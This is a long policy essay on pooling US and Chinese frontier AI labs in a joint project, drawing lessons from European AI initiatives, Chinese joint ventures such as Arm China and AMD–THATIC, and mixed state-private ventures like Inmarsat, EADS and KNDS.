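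The case for having a few leading states sign is that they could answer such questions themselves. France, Germany and Britain opened nuclear talks with Iran in 2003 without waiting for the rest of Europe. EU research law allows programmes that only some member states join and fund, though the EU would set the rules on access for other members. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* also fits this approach, since some of the smaller powers it proposes bringing together are outside the EU.

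The excluded countries would have good reason to object. Finland and Italy host large EuroHPC machines, and every member state helps pay for the EU's share. A small group also couldn't change EU trade rules or spend the EU's budget without the other governments.

Europe could also send both the EU and national governments. In the later Iran talks, the EU's High Representative sat alongside France, Germany and Britain, and the EU has a seat at the G20 next to those of France, Germany and Italy. In a joint lab, the EU could answer for money and computing time while France and the Netherlands answered for their companies. China would surely object if that gave Europe three votes to its one. Europe could resolve this by casting a single vote, as it does at ITER, and letting the governments decide how to use it.

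That seems the most workable of the three, but it would be slow. If the lab had to decide within days whether to release a dangerous model, 27 governments might not agree on Europe's vote in time.

### Would a European frontier lab help?

Europe could make a simpler offer if it owned a frontier lab. The idea of a pan-European AI lab predates ChatGPT. In a survey of the EU's AI policy, Stix (2021) listed three plans for one: a "CERN for AI", the European Lab for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), and the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE). She suggested CERN and the Human Brain Project as models.

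In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, she compared the gigafactories to CERN too. The gigafactories will belong to private consortia, so they resemble CERN only slightly.

The Centre for Future Generations published the most ambitious plan, *Building CERN for AI*, in January 2025. It proposed a research institution that would cost roughly €30–35 billion over its first three years and admit trusted non-EU countries such as Britain and Switzerland. The Commission has started much smaller, launching RAISE, a network for AI in science, in November 2025 with a pilot budget of €107 million from the EU's research programme. RAISE connects existing researchers and computers under the Commission's direction and is not a frontier lab.

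The governance of such a lab would decide who could later commit it to a project with the United States and China. If the EU created it as a joint undertaking that owned its models and machines, the governing board could contribute them under its own rules, and the Commission would have a large say. If governments founded it by treaty, as they did with CERN, each would get a vote, and Britain could join as an equal. But they would first need to ratify that treaty, and then perhaps a second one with the United States and China.

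A publicly owned lab could be set up without buying out Mistral's shareholders, though it would probably try to hire Mistral's engineers. Member states could also disagree about the new lab, starting with which country should host it.

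## What happened when Western firms formed joint ventures with state-linked Chinese partners?

The Chinese partners learned from the foreign companies, though researchers disagree about how much. Some Western firms found that their shares gave them little control. A joint venture is a company that two or more separate firms own together. China has had many since 1979, often between a private Western company and a state-owned Chinese one.

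### The 50% rule for carmakers

For decades, foreign carmakers needed a Chinese partner to build cars in China. According to the history attached to *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025), General Motors suggested this arrangement in October 1978, when its chief executive proposed a joint venture to Chinese officials, and Deng Xiaoping liked the idea. GM's board vetoed the investment, and the company did not enter China through a joint venture until 1997.

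American Motors formed the first car venture in 1983 with a partner in Beijing, and Volkswagen followed in Shanghai a year later. The early ventures mostly assembled outdated models from imported kits. China's tariffs of 180% or more on finished cars made the kits profitable for the foreign companies, but the Chinese partners learned little. In 1994 China's cabinet therefore ruled that foreign carmakers could own at most half of a venture, had to set up research centres and could no longer assemble kits.

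Bai and colleagues think officials probably capped foreign ownership at 50% as a compromise. Half the shares gave the Chinese partner a firm say over product development and purchasing, where most of the learning happens. With a lower cap, foreign companies might have feared that their partners would exploit them once they had invested, and so brought only old technology or stayed away. Foreign companies held 31%, 50%, 40% and 30% of the first four ventures, and almost always 50% of those formed after 1994. Their shares generally rose under the cap, perhaps because they trusted China's reforms more by then.

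The state owned the Chinese partners, but their goals did not always match its own. The Chinese government wanted an industry that could compete abroad. Managers at the state carmakers cared more about meeting annual production and sales targets, and the foreign companies wanted profits without giving up their technological lead. A joint AI lab could face similarly conflicting goals even if the Chinese government owned all of the Chinese half.

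When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it promised to stop demanding technology in return for market access. The promise was hard to enforce because the negotiations were secret and individual companies had little reason to complain (Prescott 2015, *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo*). When BMW entered China in 2003, it still formed a joint venture in which a Chinese partner held 50%.

China lifted the cap on foreign ownership for electric carmakers in 2018 and for all other passenger carmakers in 2022. BMW promptly raised its share of its Chinese venture from 50% to 75%. But a larger stake had become less valuable, since by 2023 Chinese brands were selling more than half of the passenger cars in China.

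### How much technology changed hands?

*Quid Pro Quo* (Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott, 2015) gives the largest estimate. It models a world economy in which companies invest in "technology capital", such as a car design, which a company can use in many countries at once. Nobody can directly observe how much of this capital foreign companies gave away in China, so the paper calculates how much China must have demanded, given the actual flows of foreign investment.

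They estimated that, by 2010, more than half of the technology owned by Chinese companies had come from foreign companies. Prescott once restates this as foreign companies having transferred more than half of what they owned in China, which is a different quantity. They also estimated that China's policy had reduced the stock of knowledge in advanced countries by about 5%, because companies had less reason to invent things they would have to share. Both estimates depend heavily on the model.

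Patents provide more direct evidence. When a Chinese and a foreign company jointly owned a Chinese patent, the Chinese company's name almost never appeared on a matching patent abroad. For example, GM's partner SAIC shared the rights to make certain cars in China but could not sell them in the United States. Otherwise, GM would have been creating a competitor in its home market.

A joint lab would have much more trouble setting such a limit. Goldstein and Salib want each country to have its own version of the model, but a model that writes software in Shanghai can serve a customer in Brazil or Ohio.

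Prescott compares the policy to a tax on foreign companies, collected in technology. A country with little technology of its own gains a lot from such a tax and loses little if other countries impose one too, so in 2015 he thought threats of retaliation would not persuade the Chinese government to drop the policy. He expected China to protect technology more as it acquired more of its own. That seems to be happening in AI, since Chinese officials have discussed limiting foreign access to the country's best models.

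#### What the carmakers learned

Bai and colleagues studied car quality using ratings from the research firm J.D. Power, which covered nearly every model made in China between 2001 and 2014 and included how often different parts went wrong. Over that period, the rate of faults in Chinese brands fell by more than 75%. These brands had 65% more faults than cars from joint ventures in 2001, and 33% more by 2014.

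Chinese carmakers could have improved for many reasons, so the researchers looked for a more specific sign of learning. BMW's cars have strong engines, while Toyota's use little fuel. If Chinese companies learn from their partners, BMW's partner Brilliance should be relatively good at engines in its own cars, and Toyota's partner FAW should be relatively good at fuel economy.

Bai and colleagues found this pattern, but it was weak. When a joint venture's model scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect of quality, the Chinese partner's own models scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese brands' models. They estimate that this accounts for 8.3% of the partners' improvement over the period. Duarte, who summarised the study for Harvard, puts the effect at 31 fewer defects per model, which presumably means per 100 cars, the unit J.D. Power uses.

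Companies might have picked partners with matching strengths, which would create the same pattern without any learning. But the pattern also appears in ventures from the 1980s and 1990s, when the Chinese partners had made almost no passenger cars and politics or luck often decided the pairings. In November 1978, for example, a Chinese minister went to Germany to see Daimler-Benz, noticed that most cars on the street were Volkswagens, and travelled some 500 km to Volkswagen's headquarters instead. The researchers also found that most buyers didn't see the two partners' cars as close substitutes, and that very few patents passed from the ventures to Chinese companies.

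Much of the knowledge seems to have spread through engineers and designers who left the joint ventures for the Chinese parents, and through suppliers that the two often shared. In a 2023 draft, Bai and colleagues estimated that job moves could explain up to 54% of the learning and shared suppliers up to 65%. These shares overlap, so they can't be added. Their 2020 draft put suppliers at only 32%, which suggests that the split is very uncertain. The data on job moves come from LinkedIn and include just 617 people who went from a joint venture to a Chinese carmaker.

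Chinese carmakers without a foreign partner learned too. In their 2020 draft, Bai and colleagues found sizeable effects on unconnected carmakers in the same city as a joint venture, even where no connected carmaker was present. They concluded that shared ownership helps knowledge spread but isn't necessary for it. They did not measure what foreign companies lost under the policy, and their data start too late to show how Chinese carmaking would have developed without it.

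#### Beyond cars

*International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers*, by Jiang, Keller and colleagues, examines joint ventures across Chinese industry using official records from 1998 to 2007. The researchers found that technology reached both the ventures' Chinese parents and other Chinese companies in the same industry. The effect on those other companies grew after China joined the World Trade Organization. The researchers suggest that foreign companies brought better technology once international rules made China's promises more believable.

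The foreign companies tended to choose partners that were already larger, more productive and more likely to receive subsidies. A simple comparison with other Chinese companies would exaggerate what the partners learned, so the study compares changes over time. In a 2018 version of the study, Jiang and colleagues estimated that joint ventures might benefit other Chinese companies about twice as much as wholly foreign-owned businesses, and that ventures with American partners had particularly large effects.

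The joint ventures also hurt some American companies that were not part of them. Choi, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimate that banning American joint ventures in China from 1999 would have raised American welfare by 1.2%. In their model, the ventures benefit large American firms but hurt smaller ones and reduce workers' real wages. *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China?* (Choi and Shin, 2025) also reports that American companies did worse in industries where Chinese partners had gained technology.

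This is a problem for any plan that relies on a lab's owners to protect their country's interests. An American lab might agree to a merger because the terms suited its shareholders, even if the merger helped Chinese rivals catch up with every other American lab. Washington would then have a reason to block it.

### Did joint ventures make Chinese carmakers complacent?

*Joint ventures and technology adoption*, by Howell (2018), finds that China's joint venture policy partly backfired. When China introduced fuel economy standards, carmakers had to add better technology or sacrifice quality. Chinese carmakers with joint ventures cut the quality and price of their own cars relative to those without.

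She attributes this to cannibalisation, meaning that a company's new product takes sales from another business it owns. Here is an example with invented numbers:

1. A state-owned carmaker earns 10,000 yuan on each car of its own brand. Its joint venture earns 20,000 on each car, and half of that goes to the state-owned carmaker.

2. Better technology would sell another 100 of its own cars and bring in 1 million yuan.

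3. But 60 of those buyers would otherwise have bought the joint venture's car. The carmaker loses 10,000 yuan on each, or 600,000 in total.

4. The improvement is therefore worth 400,000 yuan to this carmaker, but the full 1 million to a carmaker with no joint venture.

If the technology costs 700,000 yuan, only the independent carmaker will buy it.

This result was bad for China's industrial policy but could be good for a joint lab. Goldstein and Salib's plan requires both countries to put their best people and their money into the lab rather than into rivals at home. A company that earned half of the joint lab's profits would have less reason to build a competing model. But the governments would have other motives, and a share of the profits wouldn't make an army less interested in having a better model than its rival.

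### Why do the studies disagree?

Holmes and colleagues' "more than half" covers technology of all kinds across the economy, while Bai and colleagues' 8.3% covers only the extra improvement of carmakers with foreign partners, compared with other Chinese carmakers. The two figures are therefore compatible. If every Chinese carmaker had learned equally from Volkswagen's presence, the second figure would be zero, however much they had all learned.

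Bai and colleagues can also be right about learning while Howell is right about complacency. Bai and colleagues' main comparison looks at what each car is relatively good at, after removing differences in overall quality. A state-owned carmaker could therefore copy its partner's approach to engines and still spend too little on its own cars.

The disagreement about customers is harder to resolve. A parent's own cars can cannibalise the joint venture's sales only if some buyers would switch to them, and Bai and colleagues found that most buyers did not see the two as close substitutes. But this may be because the parents' own cars were cheap and basic. A much better car could have competed with the joint venture's, which would have given the parent a reason not to make one.

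Jiang and colleagues found that joint ventures benefited other Chinese companies more than wholly foreign-owned businesses did. In car parts, the 2020 draft by Bai and colleagues found no significant advantage for joint ventures. The two studies cover different industries and partly different years, so both could be correct. For an AI project, the evidence on how knowledge spreads is probably more useful than any of the percentages, because engineers who change jobs take a lot of knowledge with them, whatever the shareholders agreed.

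### Three technology ventures

Chips and software are closer to AI than cars are. Three recent ventures in these industries divided the shares quite differently.

| Venture | Ownership at the start | Formal control |
|---|---|---|
| AMD and THATIC, company holding the chip rights (2016) | AMD 51%, THATIC 49% | AMD had the majority |
| AMD and THATIC, company designing the chips (2016) | AMD 30%, THATIC 70% | THATIC had the majority |
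| Arm China (2018) | Arm 49%, a Chinese-led group of investors 51% | A board representing both |
| TikTok's US venture (2026) | ByteDance 19.9%; Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX 15% each; other investors 35.1% | Seven directors, most of them American |

#### AMD and THATIC

In 2016 the American chip designer AMD was short of money and licensed a processor design to THATIC, a Chinese company whose backers included the state-linked computer maker Sugon. AMD was to receive $293 million plus royalties. The partners set up two companies, apparently because AMD's agreement with its rival Intel restricted who could use the underlying technology. AMD owned most of the company that held the rights, and THATIC owned most of the one that designed and sold the chips. AMD stated in its annual reports that THATIC directed the venture's activities, despite AMD's majority in the first company.

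The two partners worked together well enough, but The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2019 that Pentagon officials had tried for years to stop the deal. AMD replied that it had briefed several government agencies from 2015 onwards and that none had objected. Also in June 2019, the Commerce Department put THATIC, Sugon and both joint companies on its Entity List, so AMD needed a licence to send them any more American technology.

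AMD had already said that it would not license its newer designs to the venture. The US government could end AMD's contribution, but the Chinese side kept the design it had and was already selling processors very similar to AMD's own. THATIC, now called Hygon, raised about 10.8 billion yuan when it listed in Shanghai in 2022 and has since developed further generations of chips.

#### Arm China

Arm, a British chip designer that belonged to Japan's SoftBank, sold 51% of its Chinese business in 2018 for $775 million. A Chinese private equity firm, Hopu, led the buyers, and some of their money reportedly came from state funds. The new company, Arm China, got the exclusive right to sell Arm's designs in China.

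In June 2020 Arm China's board voted 7–1 to dismiss the chief executive, Allen Wu, over an investment fund that the board said created a conflict of interest. The foreign owner, Arm, and the Chinese one, Hopu, both wanted him gone. Wu denied wrongdoing and stayed. He was the company's registered legal representative and held its seal, the stamp that makes a Chinese company's contracts and official filings binding, so the board could hardly act in the company's name without him.

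It took almost two years to remove Wu. In April 2022 the authorities in Shenzhen registered a new legal representative, and Wu lost his power to sign for Arm China. By then Arm had moved most of its interest in Arm China to SoftBank. When Arm listed in New York in 2023, it warned investors that neither it nor SoftBank controlled Arm China, which provided about a quarter of Arm's revenue.

A joint lab could have the same problem with whoever runs its Chinese site. Even if Washington and Beijing agreed to replace that person, they would depend on a local registration office to put the change into effect. If only Washington wanted the change, its board votes might have very little effect.

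#### TikTok in the United States

TikTok reverses the usual roles, because its Chinese owner, ByteDance, had to accept a local partner. A 2024 American law required ByteDance to give up control of the app in the United States and keep less than 20%, or see the app banned. The new joint venture began on 22 January 2026, with the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX as its leading investors. ByteDance kept 19.9%, and TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, got one of the seven board seats.

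The most valuable part of TikTok is the algorithm that chooses which videos people see. Beijing already required an export licence for it, and a Chinese official said in September 2025 that the deal would license it to the American side. ByteDance reportedly still owns it. The venture retrains the algorithm on American users' data, and Oracle keeps it in its American data centres. ByteDance also kept TikTok's American advertising and online shopping businesses, while the venture took over data protection and content moderation.

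The 2024 law also forbade cooperation with ByteDance on running the algorithm, and some members of Congress asked whether a licence complied. Under the law, the president decides whether a sale meets its requirements, and Donald Trump had approved the plan in September 2025.

The other investors therefore hold about 80% of the company but do not own the technology it depends on. If a joint lab licensed a model from DeepSeek or Anthropic, a 50% share of the lab would not give either government ownership of half the model. The partners would have to settle in the founding agreement who owns the original model and every later version, and whether the lab may keep using them after a partner leaves.

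### Have party organisations sought a role in foreign ventures?

Many foreign-invested companies in China have a Communist Party organisation, and most of these do little more than hold meetings and social events. In 2017 some foreign companies complained that the Party wanted a larger role, and Reuters reported that August that executives from more than a dozen European companies had met in Beijing to discuss it. One executive said that his company's state-owned partner wanted to change their agreement so that the venture would pay for the Party organisation and the Party secretary would also chair the board. He said some companies were under pressure to give the Party the final say over operations and investments.

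That November the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China publicly objected to such changes, warning that they would take authority away from joint ventures' boards and discourage investment. The evidence comes mostly from companies that did not want to be named, and nobody has counted how many agreed to the changes. At the time, every director at the meeting had to consent to a change in a joint venture's articles, so a foreign partner could refuse, although it might worry about offending officials whose permits it needed.

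In a 50-50 lab, an American veto over the articles of association would keep the Party from taking a formal role, but Party members on the staff could still report to officials.

### Is a joint venture a good model for a joint lab?

Foreign carmakers shared their technology in exchange for access to a huge market that the Chinese side controlled. Volkswagen had little to learn from the Shanghai tractor company it partnered with in 1984. American and Chinese AI labs are much closer in ability, though the American ones have far more money and chips, so each would both give and receive technology. That makes an equal split easier to defend than it was in 1984, but it also gives both sides secrets to protect.

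The parent companies also survived their joint ventures. When AMD stopped supporting its Chinese venture, it still had its engineers, its newest designs and its other customers. If a lab were absorbed into a joint project and the project ended, no separate lab would remain, and its country would have to build a new one. Joint ventures are therefore better evidence about looser forms of pooling, such as a shared data centre or a jointly trained model, than about a full merger.

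Joint ventures also run into trouble when the parent companies survive, because each parent can keep its best technology for itself. Chinese carmakers received kits of outdated models for this reason. A venture that absorbed both AI labs would leave no parent lab to hold technology back, but other labs in each home country could still do so, and researchers could move to them.

The problems at Arm China are relevant to almost any design for a joint lab, since every lab needs a site, managers and somebody with the legal power to sign for it. The AMD case is at least as relevant, because the American government, which was not a partner, ended the cooperation with an export rule. Both governments would be partners in a joint lab from the start, but a later American president or Congress could still change the rules.

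## Have state-owned and private partners pooled as equals before?

State-owned and private partners have run joint projects on roughly equal terms several times, but some of these arrangements had to change when a private owner wanted to sell. Four projects had different kinds of owner on each side: the satellite organisation Inmarsat, the aerospace group EADS, the tank maker KNDS and the international system for mining the deep seabed. (The fusion project ITER has only public bodies as members, so it never faced this problem.)

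### Inmarsat's designated signatories

Inmarsat ran satellites that let ships make telephone calls and send distress messages. The United States and the Soviet Union were founding members when its treaty took effect in July 1979, although a private company held the American share and a state organisation held the Soviet one.

The founders managed this with designated signatories, which are organisations that states name to hold their shares of a joint project. The United Nations' *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* (1979) contains the treaty, which bound the states, and an operating agreement, which dealt with the money. Each state either signed the operating agreement itself or named one organisation, public or private, to sign it.

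The United States named Comsat, a private company. The Soviet Union named the state organisation Morsvyaz'sputnik, which also signed for Ukraine and Byelorussia. Britain's signatory was the Post Office, and Bulgaria's was a state shipping company. The device worked like this:

1. Each state had one vote in an assembly, which met every two years to review general policy.

2. The signatories paid for the satellites, received the returns and voted in a smaller council, which made the business decisions.

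3. Each state had to instruct its signatory as far as its own law allowed, and make sure that the signatory didn't break the treaty.

4. The state was not liable for its signatory's debts under the operating agreement.

5. If a signatory withdrew, its state had to name another, take over the role itself or leave.

Inmarsat tied each signatory's investment to its use of the system. It split the charge for each call equally between the ship's country and the country on land. If a Norwegian tanker made a $100 call to New York, Norway's signatory and Comsat, the American signatory, each got credit for $50 of use. Each signatory's share of the year's credits became its share of the investment, and normally of the votes.

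A signatory whose share grew had to pay for the increase. If Inmarsat's assets were worth $150 million and Comsat's share rose from 20% to 22%, Comsat would owe 2% of $150 million, or $3 million. The valuation came from Inmarsat's own accounts, based on what its property had cost, minus depreciation and debts. Nobody had to value Comsat or Morsvyaz'sputnik as a whole.

#### The opening shares

Inmarsat had no record of use when it started, so the negotiators listed opening shares in an annex. The United States got 17%, Britain 12%, and the Soviet Union, together with Ukraine and Byelorussia, 11%. The shares added up to 101.45%, and scaling them to 100% would have given Comsat, the American signatory, about 16.8% and the Soviet side about 10.8%.

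The annex also let signatories take more than their listed share if others took less, or if the agreements had not taken effect within two years, which in the end took almost three. The two superpowers ended up with larger shares than the annex listed, about 23% for Comsat and 14% for the Soviet side.

So the two followed the same rules but were not equal. Important decisions needed the support of a majority of council members who together held at least two-thirds of the votes. Neither superpower could block a decision alone, and the treaty normally limited any signatory to 25% of the votes.

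#### How private was Comsat?

Comsat had private shareholders, but it was closer to the government than most companies are. Congress created it through a 1962 law, and the president appointed some of its directors. Three government agencies instructed it on how to represent the United States, according to the GAO, which audits the government for Congress. Washington could therefore commit Comsat to an international partnership much more easily than it could commit Anthropic.

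Inmarsat kept working through the last decade of the Cold War. Gleason, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that by 1997 the US government wanted to restructure it to allow more competition. Inmarsat became a private company in 1999. Telenor (2001), the Norwegian telephone company, reported that it had become the largest owner in September 2000 by buying shares from Lockheed Martin, which had taken over Comsat. Telenor held 15%, the most any owner was allowed.

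The device had not brought the Soviet Union into Intelsat, an earlier satellite organisation where Comsat was also the American signatory. Comsat held about 61% of Intelsat at the start, and Gleason said that one purpose of the organisation was to offset Soviet dominance in space. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik. Intelsat and the later organisation both faced the problem of having different kinds of owner, so American dominance better explains why the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat.

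### EADS

EADS, which later became Airbus, began in July 2000 as a merger of French, German and Spanish aerospace companies. The German company, DASA, belonged to the private carmaker DaimlerChrysler. The French one, Aerospatiale-Matra, belonged partly to the state and partly to private shareholders, chiefly the media and defence group Lagardère. The Spanish one, CASA, was state-owned.

The founders gave the French and German sides comparable blocks of about 30% each, according to Lagardère's announcement of the merger. The French state and Lagardère each came to own half of the French block, which gave DaimlerChrysler a private counterpart and kept the French state's stake at about 15%.

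The French, German and Spanish shareholders agreed to vote together through a partnership. FlightGlobal reported that France and Germany each had four directors on its board, and Spain had one. The founders registered it in the Netherlands to keep it neutral, according to another FlightGlobal article.

Until 2007, EADS also had two chairmen and two chief executives, one French and one German in each role. This balanced the countries but didn't make their engineers work as one team. The A380 airliner fell far behind schedule in 2006, partly because German and French sites had used different versions of their design software, so some of the wiring didn't fit.

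In December 2012, the shareholders agreed to end the pact. CAPA's *EADS governance and shareholding structure receives major overhaul* (2012) reported that Daimler and Lagardère would greatly reduce their stakes, while France and Germany would hold up to 12% each and Spain about 4%. The deal gave the German government its first direct stake, according to City AM's *Shareholders clinch deal on EADS structure*, while France gave up its vetoes over industrial policy.

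France kept some protection by contract. It planned a separate agreement with EADS that was expected to cover ballistic missiles, The Local reported in *Berlin and Paris revamp strategic EADS holdings* (2012). Another clause would stop any new shareholder from acquiring more than 15%.

#### The failed merger with BAE

Two months earlier, EADS had given up on a merger with the British arms company BAE Systems. BAE was privately owned, although the British government held a golden share that limited foreign control. EADS's shareholders would have owned 60% of the combined group and BAE's 40%.

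State shareholdings were part of the problem. The French state's 15% of EADS would have become 9% of the new group (0.6 × 15%). Britain wanted France and Germany to stay below 10% each, partly because BAE sold a great deal to the Pentagon and had to show that foreign governments didn't control it. But France would not rule out buying Lagardère's stake, which would have raised the French state's share to 13.5%.

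State shareholdings explain Germany's opposition less well, since the German government had no direct stake in EADS at the time. It wanted a stake equal to France's, but it also wanted to protect German jobs and have a headquarters in Germany. It could have sought jobs and a headquarters even if both companies had been entirely private. Thomas Enders, EADS's chief executive, blamed the German government for the deal's failure.

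Some investors disliked the deal for other reasons. Invesco, BAE's largest shareholder with about 13%, doubted the deal's commercial logic and worried about state influence. British takeover rules also gave the companies only until 10 October, four weeks after the talks became public.

City AM noted that the new EADS shareholder agreement borrowed many mechanisms from the failed deal. If France and Germany could accept equal, limited stakes in December, such stakes were probably not the only obstacle in October. But an agreement covering only EADS was easier to reach because it didn't have to satisfy the British government, and the earlier failure may have made France and Germany more willing to compromise.

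### KNDS

KNDS was the most evenly divided of these projects. It began in 2015 as a merger of the French tank maker Nexter and Germany's Krauss-Maffei Wegmann. Giat Industries, which belongs to the French state, took half, and Wegmann, a holding company of the Bode and Braunbehrens families, took the other half. The merged group had a Dutch parent company and at first two chief executives, much as EADS had.

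This gave France and Germany equal shares but didn't give their governments equal control. The French state could vote half the shares, while two families voted the German half and the German government couldn't make them vote as it wanted. DW's *Why is Germany taking a big stake in a major tankmaker?* (2026) reported that when the families decided to sell, the German government wanted a stake equal to France's.

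In June 2026, the German and French governments agreed that Germany would buy 40% of KNDS from the families and France would cut its stake to 40%. The remaining 20% would go to investors through a stock market listing (Defense News, *Tank maker KNDS plans stock market listing, Germany to buy 40% stake*, 2026). The governments' joint statement of 22 June allows for a later review of their shareholdings (Bundesregierung, the German federal government, 2026).

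Germany wanted the same governance rights as France in the tank maker KNDS, even if it later reduced its stake (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *Germany seeks 40% stake in tank maker KNDS to secure defense influence*). Neither state could go below 30% for ten years without the other's consent, according to Portal Obronny's *Rząd Niemiec przejmuje udziały w KNDS*. The same article reported that the German business earned 57% of KNDS's revenue. The two governments therefore accepted equal stakes even though the German business had become the larger half.

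#### The price of parity

KNDS and its owners postponed the listing and then, in September, shelved it because investors were valuing arms companies much lower. The families considered other buyers, including the Czech arms group CSG, according to Portal Obronny's *Rząd Niemiec przejmuje kontrolę nad producentem Leopardów*. The German government saw a sale to a foreign buyer as a serious threat to its security interests.

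In early November Germany agreed to buy the owner families' entire 50% of KNDS. The finance ministry wanted equal standing with France and to avoid being outvoted on central questions, according to a letter described in Reuters' *Bund mit Eigentümerfamilien über KNDS-Einstieg einig* (2026). Each government still plans to sell 10 percentage points if the market recovers.

Observator News' *Germania cumpără cu 6,6 mld. euro jumătate din compania de armament KNDS* put the price at €6.6 billion. It started from a valuation of €11.2 billion for the whole company:

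(0.5 × 11.2) + 1.0 premium = €6.6 billion

In June the German parliament's budget committee had approved up to €7.2 billion for a 40% stake. Berlin got a larger stake for less money, but only because share prices had fallen. The families had refused to sell to stock market investors at those prices, and the premium made up part of the difference.

The families aimed to sign the sale in November and complete it in December, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bericht* (2026). So by late November the German state stake was agreed in principle but not yet completed.

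The purchase has critics. Enders, who now chairs KNDS's supervisory board, preferred a stock market listing. Hinz (2026), in *Eine KNDS-Verstaatlichung wäre ein Sonder-Unvermögen*, doubts that two national bureaucracies will run a company well. A state stake gives Berlin the votes it lacked, but it also lets disputes between Paris and Berlin reach the company directly, which could slow decisions.

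### Mining the deep seabed

In the 1970s several countries expected to mine nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese from the deep ocean floor. The Soviet Union and India were exploring through state bodies. Four private consortia, with members from the United States, Canada, Japan and several European countries, did most of the Western exploration.

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind and created an International Seabed Authority to manage it. State enterprises and private companies could both apply for mining contracts, but a member state had to sponsor them. The sponsor had to make reasonable rules to ensure its miner complied with the convention, much as Inmarsat's members were responsible for their signatories.

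The Authority would also have its own mining company, called the Enterprise. To give it good sites, the convention used a method that works like one child cutting a cake and another choosing a slice:

1. An applicant proposes an area large enough for two mining operations.

2. The applicant divides it into two parts of equal estimated value.

3. The Authority chooses one part and reserves it for the Enterprise or for developing countries.

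4. The applicant gets the other part.

An applicant that made one part much better than the other risked losing the better part, so the Authority had some protection even though the applicant knew more about the area.

#### The pioneer investors

Some explorers had already spent a lot of money by 1982, so the conference added a resolution that gave these "pioneer investors" priority. It named France, India, Japan and the Soviet Union, and left places for the four private consortia. Pioneers in both groups had to have spent at least $30 million before 1983. This rule compared state enterprises with private companies by their spending on the same activity, regardless of their value as businesses.

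The rules still differed slightly. The Soviet Union had to sign the convention before its enterprise could qualify, but a consortium with American members could qualify without the United States signing, as long as another member's country did. Soviet diplomats called this discrimination, and it was one reason the Soviet Union abstained in the conference's vote to adopt the convention.

Seven pioneers registered between 1987 and 1994: one each from India, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, China and South Korea, and one formed by several countries, most of them socialist. All were states or had strong state backing, though the French and Japanese ones had private participants. None of the four Western consortia registered, even though the resolution had made room for private companies.

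#### Why did the United States stay out?

Ronald Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign. His administration objected to several of the mining rules:

- Companies could have to sell their mining technology to the Enterprise if it couldn't buy similar equipment elsewhere.
- The Authority could limit production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.
- Member states had to help finance the Enterprise, which would then compete with private miners.
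- A later conference could change the system and bind the United States without its consent.

Washington also wanted more influence in the Authority's council. Some of these complaints were about private ownership and some were about sovereignty.

The 1994 agreement on the mining rules met most of the objections. It removed the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and member states' obligation to fund the Enterprise. It also required the Enterprise to start through joint ventures and follow the same rules as other miners. The agreement guaranteed the United States a council seat if it joined, by reserving one for the country that had the largest economy when the convention took effect.

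Germany and Britain refused to sign in 1982 but joined after the change. Bill Clinton signed the 1994 agreement and sent it to the Senate with the convention, but the Senate has never voted on either. Many senators still objected to giving an international body authority over American mining. In April 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, outside the international system.

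Lockheed Martin, an American company, had belonged to one of the four consortia. Its British subsidiary obtained exploration contracts with Britain as its sponsor, so a private American owner could take part in the system even while the American government stayed out.

### What explains the results?

| Case | Owners | What made them comparable | Military stakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inmarsat | Private company for the United States, state body for the Soviet Union | Designated signatories; shares tied to use | Low, between rivals | Worked for 20 years, then became a private company |
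| EADS | French state and Lagardère; private DaimlerChrysler; Spanish state | Equal French and German blocks in a voting pact | High, between allies | Lasted 12 years; both governments then took equal stakes |
| EADS–BAE merger | State and private shareholders in EADS; private ones in BAE | Proposed limits on state stakes | High, between allies | Failed in 2012 |
| KNDS | French state and a German family firm | A 50-50 Dutch parent company | High, between allies | Still operating; Germany is buying the family's half |
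| Seabed mining | State enterprises and private consortia | State sponsors and a common spending test | Low, between rivals | State-backed pioneers joined; the United States stayed out |

Inmarsat, EADS and KNDS all began with a mix of state and private owners and worked for more than a decade, so matching owners weren't necessary at the start. But EADS and KNDS both moved towards matching state stakes because the private German owners wanted to sell, while France had no wish to leave the arms business. A balance between a state and a private company therefore depends partly on how long the company wants to stay, and the company's home government may have to pay to restore it when the company leaves.

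Inmarsat dealt with this better. A state whose signatory withdrew had to replace it or leave too, so the country's place in the project didn't depend on one company's plans. Inmarsat also ended up with owners of the same kind, but by selling the whole system to private investors.

A neutral entity probably helped partners pool as equals. Inmarsat owned or leased its own satellites, and KNDS gave its French and German owners equal shares in a company under Dutch law. The planned merger of EADS and BAE had no such entity, because the two would have remained separate listed companies with identical boards. But neutrality wasn't enough for the seabed system, which had a neutral Authority that the United States still didn't join. Neutrality also didn't remove national interests from EADS, whose factories stayed where they were.

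Low military stakes made cooperation between rivals easier. Inmarsat's treaty limited the organisation to peaceful purposes and left national security satellites outside its rules, so the superpowers could share a telephone service for ships without sharing their military communications. France and Germany did pool tank making, but they are allies. The seabed system also had low military stakes, but the United States still did not join.

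These cases can't separate the three explanations, because the conditions changed together. The projects between rivals had low military stakes, while the projects with high stakes were between allies. No two rivals pooled a technology that both considered decisive in war, which a joint AI lab would require. All the projects also reached a signed agreement or a public merger plan. Talks that collapsed earlier over ownership would have left much less evidence, so failure may be more common than the table suggests.

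## How could a partner check that a promised lab was really handed over?

A partner could check fairly well that a lab it knew about had joined the project, but would find it much harder to establish that the other country had no second lab. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains that a state can prove it has an AI system by showing it at work, but has no comparable way to prove that it lacks one.

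A government that handed over its labs would be making four claims:

1. Its list of labs is complete.
2. The lab that joins is the real one, with its best staff, models, methods and computing power.
3. No parallel programme continues outside the project.
4. The former owner has given up control.

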